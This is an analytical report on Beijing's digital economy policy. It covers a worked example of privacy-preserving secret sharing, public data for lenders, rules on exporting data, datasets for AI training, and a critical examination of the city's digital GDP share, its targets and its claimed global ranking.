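Data is easy to copy, so a seller may lose control of it with the first sale. Privacy-preserving computation can prevent this by letting a buyer obtain an answer without receiving the underlying records. The city's 2022 measures for opening up the digital economy describe the aim as data that is "usable but not visible", with use that the seller can control and meter.

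One common method, secret sharing, needs only addition in its simplest form. Suppose a small firm owes 70 to Bank A and 50 to Bank B. A third lender wants to know the total, but neither bank wants to reveal its figure. They agree to count from 0 to 999 and start again at 0, so that 1,070 becomes 70.

Bank A picks a random number, 412, and works out that it must add 658 to reach 70 on this scale, since 412 + 658 = 1,070. It keeps 412 and sends 658 to Bank B. Bank B splits its 50 in the same way into 835 and 215, sends 835 to Bank A and keeps 215.

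| | Held by Bank A | Held by Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's 70 | 412 | 658 |
| Shares of B's 50 | 835 | 215 |
| Total on the 0–999 scale | 247 | 873 |

Each bank sends its total to the lender, which adds 247 and 873 to get 1,120 and keeps only the last three digits, as agreed. The result, 120, is the firm's combined debt. Bank B has seen only 658 from Bank A, and because A chose its first number at random, 658 is equally consistent with every possible debt.

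The lender has to be a separate party, because if the two banks swapped totals, Bank A could subtract its own 70 from 120 and learn B's figure. Secret sharing hides the inputs, but the answer can still reveal them. It also doesn't verify that a bank entered a true number. More complicated calculations, such as training an AI model, require many more exchanges between the parties and run much more slowly.

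### Public records for lenders

Lending was also one of the first practical uses of pooled data in Beijing. Small firms often have no borrowing history, so banks find them expensive to assess. The city set up a financial public data zone that gathers government records on businesses. In mid-2021 it held about 1.8 billion records on more than 2 million businesses, according to a report by the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, though another entry in the same report puts the total at 1.9 billion. The records came from 27 departments, including tax and market regulation.

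The zone supplied records to 28 financial institutions at a municipal centre that helps small businesses get their first loan. A bank could use the records to check an applicant that had never borrowed. The bureau did not mention privacy-preserving computation in its entries on the zone and gave no figures for loans made or defaults avoided. In 2022 the city also encouraged financial institutions to share their own business data, using blockchain and privacy-preserving methods.

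The city's open data platform is for the public, unlike the data zones, which serve approved users. The platform offered 1.4 billion records in 2025, and the Beijing Municipal Government aims for 1.7 billion by 2030, an increase of about 21 percent. By these counts, the lenders' zone held more in 2021 than the public platform did in 2025, but the comparison is rough because a record can be a single entry or a whole file.

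National rules from 2025 also govern what authorised operators may charge for public data. According to *地方数据国企如何走出"省界"？* (Beijing News, 2026), operators must supply it free for public administration and charitable purposes, but may charge commercial users enough to cover costs and a reasonable profit, under a government cap. They may not develop further products from the data they supply, which should keep them from competing with their customers.

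### Sending data abroad

Under the 2021 plan, the exchange was also to become a hub for cross-border data trade, which meant attracting foreign data and buyers just as national law was making data exports harder. Under rules that followed the data laws of 2021, a company that wants to send large amounts of personal information, or any "important data", abroad has to pass a security review by the national internet regulator. The regulator had not clearly defined "important data" by 2023, so firms often couldn't tell in advance whether the review applied to them.

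In its 22 opening measures of May 2022, the Beijing Municipal Government sought permission to carry out the first stage of security reviews of data exports locally and to pilot two lighter procedures, certification and standard contracts. It also planned a service centre to help selected firms assess their own data exports. Another measure allowed officials to reduce or waive liability for mistakes in data sharing if the work followed the approved direction of reform.

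A larger change came from the national regulator in 2024, when it allowed free-trade zones to write a "negative list" of data that still needs the usual procedures. A firm in the zone can export anything not on the list without a security review, a standard contract or certification. Beijing's cyberspace office and two other departments issued the current version in 2026. (The 2022 measures also promised a "negative list", but that one was for data that nobody may trade.)

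The list eases the conflict between opening and security by changing the default, so that data may leave the country unless officials have listed it. A firm can check the list before it builds a business on exporting data. Officials now make the security decision when they draft the list, which the city must file with the national authorities before it takes effect. A long or vaguely worded list would restore most of the old restrictions.

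Beijing also wants to attract data from abroad. The 2026 plan calls for a platform to process data for customers worldwide, and the Daxing airport zone is building an "international data port".

### Data for AI models

The 2021 plan already called for large sample databases for AI, as part of the urban supercomputing centre, but its main markets for data were finance, health, self-driving cars and industry. The rise of large language models gave the exchange a new kind of customer. On 5 July 2023 the Beijing Academy of Science and Technology and an AI research institute signed a deal with the exchange for model training data. Seven of the academy's datasets, including collections on government texts, urban flooding and small-molecule drugs, also received registration certificates, according to BJAST (2023).

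By 2026, supporting AI had become a main purpose of the city's data policy. The Beijing Municipal Government now plans datasets for general knowledge, specialist fields and model testing, and standards for judging the datasets' quality. It supports large-scale synthetic data, which is generated by software rather than collected from the world. It also wants high-end labelling bases, where people and software add the labels that many models learn from, such as the outline of a tumour on a scan.

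The city also plans wider use of an AI data sandbox. This is usually a controlled computing environment, not a regulatory sandbox, and it lets developers work with sensitive data without taking a copy away. A related platform would offer data, computing power and models in one place. City and district governments already issue "data vouchers" to AI firms as well as the computing vouchers, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Value Added in Beijing's Digital Economy Sector Grows by 7.8 Percent* (2026).

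The Beijing Data Group is to become the main state company in this market. The city assembled it from existing businesses, including Capital Information, which builds government computer systems, and the digital certificate company BJCA. Combining data operations, security certification and trading in one group could spare customers some of the negotiation that Fu and Zheng describe. It also gives a city-owned company a good deal of control over the market.

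On 20 October 2026, six weeks after Beijing published its plan, the central government founded a national counterpart to the group, the National Data Group, in Xiong'an, the new city south of Beijing. Science and Technology Daily, in *全国一体化数据市场建设补上关键一环* (2026), attributed the timing partly to AI, arguing that its bottleneck was moving from computing power to data. The founders have not yet settled how the company will divide the work with China's more than 100 local data groups.

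## The digital share of GDP and the reported results

Trade on the data exchange, about 5 billion yuan a year, is tiny compared with Beijing's digital economy. The city reported digital economy value added of 2.42 trillion yuan for 2025, or 46.4 percent of GDP, according to Jiemian's *Beijing GDP grows 5.4% in 2025, data show*. The 2021 plan had aimed for about 50 percent. Both figures depend heavily on what statisticians count as digital.

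### What counts as digital

The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Statistics' *Beijing Statistical Yearbook 2023* (2023) defines a firm's value added as the value of what it produces minus the goods and services, other than long-lived equipment, that it uses up in production. Adding up value added across all firms gives GDP without counting any product twice. Revenue is much larger than value added. Beijing's core digital firms took in 5.59 trillion yuan in 2023, more than the whole city's GDP.

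Since 2021 a national classification has sorted digital activity into five categories. Four form the core: making digital products, selling and servicing them, applying digital technology (mainly software, telecoms and internet services), and businesses driven by data, such as online platforms. The fifth, "digital efficiency improvement", covers output in other industries that depends on digital technology. In 2025 the core made up 29.3 percent of Beijing's GDP and efficiency improvement another 17.1 percent. Information and software alone made up 23.4 percent of GDP, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing's Information and Software Industry Revenue Accounts for a Quarter* (2026).

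The core is fairly easy to count because most of its firms sell little except digital products, but measuring efficiency improvement requires a judgement about every firm. Beijing's municipal statistics bureau asks each factory how many of its workshops or production lines are "smart (digital)" and how much they produced. A line qualifies if it uses technologies such as AI, 5G or simulation, with no stated minimum.

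Suppose a machinery plant makes 100 million yuan of goods a year and installs AI inspection software on a line that produces 60 million yuan of those goods. The plant can now report 60 million yuan of digital output, up from none. If a quarter of that output is value added, the reported digital economy grows by 15 million yuan, even if the software saved the plant only 1 million yuan and the plant sold no more machines than before.

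Service firms have more latitude in estimating their digital revenue. They may base it on the share of sales they make online, the share of staff or pay devoted to digital work, or the share of spending that goes to digital technology. A consultancy with 10 percent of its sales online, 25 percent of its staff in digital work and 5 percent of its spending on digital technology could therefore report 10, 25 or 5 percent of its revenue as digital. The bureau does not publish the returns, so outsiders cannot see which method firms prefer.

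The city announced its 2025 result of 46.4 percent seven weeks before the 16 March 2026 deadline for firms to file their 2025 returns, so the figure was at first an early estimate, though the city used it again in September's plan. Banks and insurers first joined the survey with the 2025 returns, which could change the total because Beijing has a large financial sector.

Estimates of the national digital economy can depend heavily on the method used. *China's digital push accelerates* (Li, 2026) reported that the National Data Administration put China's digital economy at 49 trillion yuan in 2025, about 35 percent of GDP. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute with its own method, had already put it at 59.2 trillion yuan, or 43.8 percent of GDP, for 2024.

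### The targets

| Source of the target | Digital share of GDP | Nearest result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 outline | 55% by 2022 | 43.3% in the first half of 2022 |
| 2021 plan | About 50% by 2025 | 46.4% in 2025 |
| 2026 plan | Over 50% by 2030 | Not yet due |

The drop in the target from 55 to about 50 percent probably reflects a change in what the city was measuring rather than lower ambition. The national classification came out between the 2020 outline and the 2021 plan. When the city released the plan, it put the digital share for 2020 at a little over 40 percent, according to Xinhua Silk Road. Beijing would hardly have aimed to go from there to 55 percent in two years, so the target set in 2020 most likely used a broader definition, under which the city was already much closer to 55 percent.

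If that definition added about nine points, roughly the gap between the two national estimates, then 55 percent on the old measure was equivalent to about 46 percent on the new one. The 2021 plan would then have raised the target while allowing three more years to reach it. This is an inference, since neither document gives a method for calculating the share.

The new classification cannot explain the later delay. Under the 2026 plan, Beijing has until 2030 to pass a level it had meant to reach in 2025, but it still aims to become a benchmark city by 2030.

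The 3.6-point shortfall in 2025 equals about 190 billion yuan. The Beijing Municipal Government reported that digital value added had grown by nearly 60 percent since 2020, or a little under 10 percent a year, well above the 7.5 percent target in the city's five-year outline. But GDP grew too, by roughly 6 percent a year at current prices, so the digital economy would have had to grow by about 11.5 percent a year to make up half of GDP in 2025.

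The growth target and the share target were inconsistent. A digital economy that starts at 40 percent of GDP and grows by 7.5 percent a year reaches 50 percent after five years only if GDP grows by less than 3 percent a year. Beijing's GDP grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, even after adjustment for inflation.

### The yearly figures

Official figures for the whole period come from two different sets of accounts:

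| Year | Value added (trillion yuan) | Growth | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 1.44 at first; about 1.51 implied later | No figure | Over 40% at first; 39.0% implied later |
| 2021 | 1.6 | 13.1% | 40.4% |
| 2022 | About 1.73, implied by the 2023 figures | No figure | 43.3% (first half only) |
| 2023 | 1.88 | 8.5% | 42.9% |
| 2024 | 2.0 at first; over 2.2 later | About 7.5% at first; 7.7% later | 45% |
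| 2025 | 2.42 | 8.7% | 46.4% |

The figures for 2021 are from Xinhua's *Beijing posts handsome data in 2021 as China's digital economy pacesetter* (2022), and those for 2023 are from Xinhua's *Thriving digital economy added value contributes over 40 pct to Beijing's GDP* (2024). The half-year share for 2022 is from Du Yan's September 2022 report.

The reported totals for 2024 are inconsistent. Growth of 7.7 percent on 1.88 trillion yuan gives 2.02 trillion, which fits the 2 trillion reported in Xinhua's *Added Value of Beijing's Digital Economy Sector Reaches CNY 2 Trillion* (2025). A few months later, Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *How to Build a Benchmark City for the Global Digital Economy?* put the total for the same year at more than 2.2 trillion.

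The difference almost certainly comes from the fifth national economic census, after which the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Statistics revised its past GDP figures. GDP shows the same break as the digital total. The first figures for 2023 imply a GDP of 4.38 trillion yuan, while *Beijing's 2024 GDP hits $683.8b, up 5.2%* (Du Juan, 2025) gives 4.98 trillion for 2024, 14 percent more. Growth of 5.2 percent would imply a 2023 GDP of about 4.73 trillion, 8 percent above the first figure. The digital total for 2023 needs a similar upward revision, of about 9 percent.

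Comparisons across the break are misleading. Comparing the original 1.88 trillion for 2023 with 2.42 trillion for 2025 gives growth of 29 percent in two years, but the reported growth rates compound to only 17 percent. The Beijing Municipal Government seems to have made this kind of mistake on its digital economy portal, where it reports that the digital share rose by 3.5 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. That implies a 2024 share of 42.9 percent, which is the unrevised figure for 2023. Measured from the 45 percent share for 2024, the rise was about 1.4 points.

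### What the 2030 target requires

The Beijing Municipal Government expects the digital economy to grow by about 8 percent a year until 2030. If GDP grows at a rate *g*, the share in 2030 will be

46.4 percent × (1.08 ÷ (1 + *g*))⁵.

The digital share passes 50 percent only if *g* is below about 6.4 percent a year at current prices. The city's latest five-year outline, which its legislature approved in January 2026, sets a GDP growth target of 4.5 to 5 percent, normally measured after inflation. If GDP grows at that rate and prices stay flat, the digital share would cross 50 percent in 2028 and reach 53 to 55 percent by 2030. The digital economy's growth could even slow to 6 to 7 percent and the share would still meet the 50 percent target.

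Inflation is the main threat to this. If rising prices pushed GDP growth to 7 percent while the digital economy still grew by 8 percent, the digital share would be only 48.6 percent in 2030. Recent price changes have helped the city. In 2025, GDP grew by 5.4 percent at constant prices but by only about 4.5 percent at current prices.

The digital share also rises when other industries do badly, so a property slump moves Beijing closer to its target. This is a serious flaw in the measure. Going by the reported totals, Beijing's non-digital economy grew by little more than 1 percent at current prices in 2025. Jiemian reported that retail sales fell by 2.9 percent and property investment by 15.5 percent. If the non-digital economy had grown by 5 percent, the same digital output would have made up about 45.5 percent of GDP.

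### Second in the world

In early 2026 the city announced that it had come second in the 2025 Global Digital Economy Benchmark City Index. It did not name the organisation behind the index or the city in first place, and it gave no indicators or scores. The ranking is close to useless as evidence because readers can't tell how far Beijing is behind the leader or what it is good at.

Beijing probably produced the ranking itself, since the index has the same name as the city's goal and the 2021 plan required officials to develop one, but this is not proof. The 2026 plan again includes developing a benchmark-city index, which is odd if a finished one was already in use. The new index may be meant to track Beijing's progress rather than rank it against other cities.

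Beijing has reasonable grounds for building its own index. GDP shares are of little use for comparing Beijing with Tokyo or London, because statisticians elsewhere don't use the Chinese categories. General city rankings also tend to leave out some of the plan's priorities, such as the valuation of data assets. An index with published data and weights would let officials see where Beijing lags and let critics recalculate the result.

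Whoever chooses and weights the indicators can largely determine which city ranks first. For example, if one city scores 90 for data trading and 60 for research, and a rival scores 40 and 85, the first city wins by 75 to 62.5 with equal weights. If data trading counts for only a tenth of the total, the rival wins by 80.5 to 63. Two of the five dimensions in the Beijing Municipal Government's 2021 design concern the valuation and trading of data, and the city had set up a data exchange earlier that year. London could have an excellent digital economy and still score badly on those two dimensions, simply because British firms trade data privately.

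Other rankings provide only a limited outside check. Li described a 2026 report on digital economy cities that places Beijing in a leading group with Tokyo, Singapore, New York and London. Its criteria are broad, including low-carbon development and residents' experience, but its publishers released it at Beijing's own Global Digital Economy Conference. A research team at Beijing's Capital University of Economics and Business also put the city among the world's leading cities.

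The World Internet of Things Convention and its partners ranked Beijing first in a group of "demonstration cities", according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Tops First Batch of Global Intelligently Interconnected Digital Economy Demonstration Cities* (2025). The city's account cites more than 200,000 digitally capable companies and a digital economy of over 2.5 trillion yuan. Both figures are totals, which favour a city of nearly 22 million people. These lists make it plausible that Beijing is among the leaders, but they can't confirm that it ranks second.

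### The top 100 companies

The 2021 plan's goal of attracting more than 30 percent of the world's top 100 digital firms by market value should be easier to check, but the city has not reported a result for it. The closest claim on its portal is that Beijing has more of China's top 100 internet companies than any other Chinese city, which is a much easier standard to meet.

The goal also cannot be scored as written, because it specifies no list of digital firms and "attract" could mean a headquarters, a research centre or a sales office. Beijing may have passed 30 percent before the plan existed if offices count, but the goal is close to unreachable if only headquarters do, since American companies dominate the top of any such list and two of China's largest digital firms, Tencent and Alibaba, are based in Shenzhen and Hangzhou.

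### How much the plan caused

Beijing had most of its digital industries before August 2021. On the later figures, they already made up 39 percent of GDP in 2020, so only the rise of 7.4 points since then remains to be explained. Officials often cite the sector's contribution to growth, which Xinhua's *Beijing's digital economy growth outpaces GDP in H1* (2024) puts at over 60 percent for the first half of 2024. But any sector that makes up 44 percent of the economy and grows by 7.8 percent while GDP grows by 5.4 percent will account for over 60 percent of growth, whatever the reason for its success.

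The timing of the growth provides little evidence that the plan caused it. The fastest growth in the series, 13.1 percent, came in 2021, when the plan was in force for only five months and the economy was recovering from the pandemic. In the later years for which the city gave a rate, growth was between 7.5 and 8.7 percent.

The core has grown faster than efficiency improvement. In 2021 the core was about 22 percent of GDP and efficiency improvement about 18.5 percent, or 733 billion yuan. By 2025 the core had risen to 29.3 percent and efficiency improvement had fallen to 17.1 percent. The census revision makes this comparison rough, but it does not affect the 2025 growth rates. The core grew by 10.4 percent that year, against about 6 percent for efficiency improvement, and accounted for roughly three-quarters of digital growth.

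So the gains came mainly from software and internet companies, in which Beijing was already strong. The plan had put at least as much weight on spreading digital technology to the rest of the economy. That effort made some progress. The Beijing Municipal Government reports that the share of large firms using digital technologies rose from 40 percent in 2021 to 70 percent in 2024. This increase is hard to reconcile with a flat or falling efficiency share. Perhaps many firms adopted tools that changed little about how they work.

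Beijing's core digital industries have grown faster than China's. The national core was worth 14.09 trillion yuan in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Value Added of China’s Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025), and Li expected it to exceed 14.7 trillion in 2025. That implies growth of at least 4 percent, against Beijing's 10.4. City policy may explain part of the difference, but so may the mix of industries. Manufacturing makes up 34 percent of the national core by value added, but it brought in only 10 percent of the revenue of Beijing's core in 2023. A boom in AI and software would therefore lift Beijing more than the country even without any action by the city.

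Activity traced directly to the city's projects is small compared with the roughly 900 billion yuan the digital economy added between 2020 and 2025. The data exchange's total trade of 17 billion yuan equals less than 2 percent of that sum. Indirect effects could be larger, for instance if easier road testing or cheaper computing persuaded companies to expand in Beijing instead of elsewhere.

Shanghai and Shenzhen are the natural comparisons for Beijing, since they had the same national policies and AI boom but not Beijing's plan. A fair test would need their core and efficiency figures for 2020 and 2025, under the 2021 classification and with the census revisions applied to both years. Both cities also had their own digital policies, so even a clear lead for Beijing would show only that its policies had worked better than theirs.
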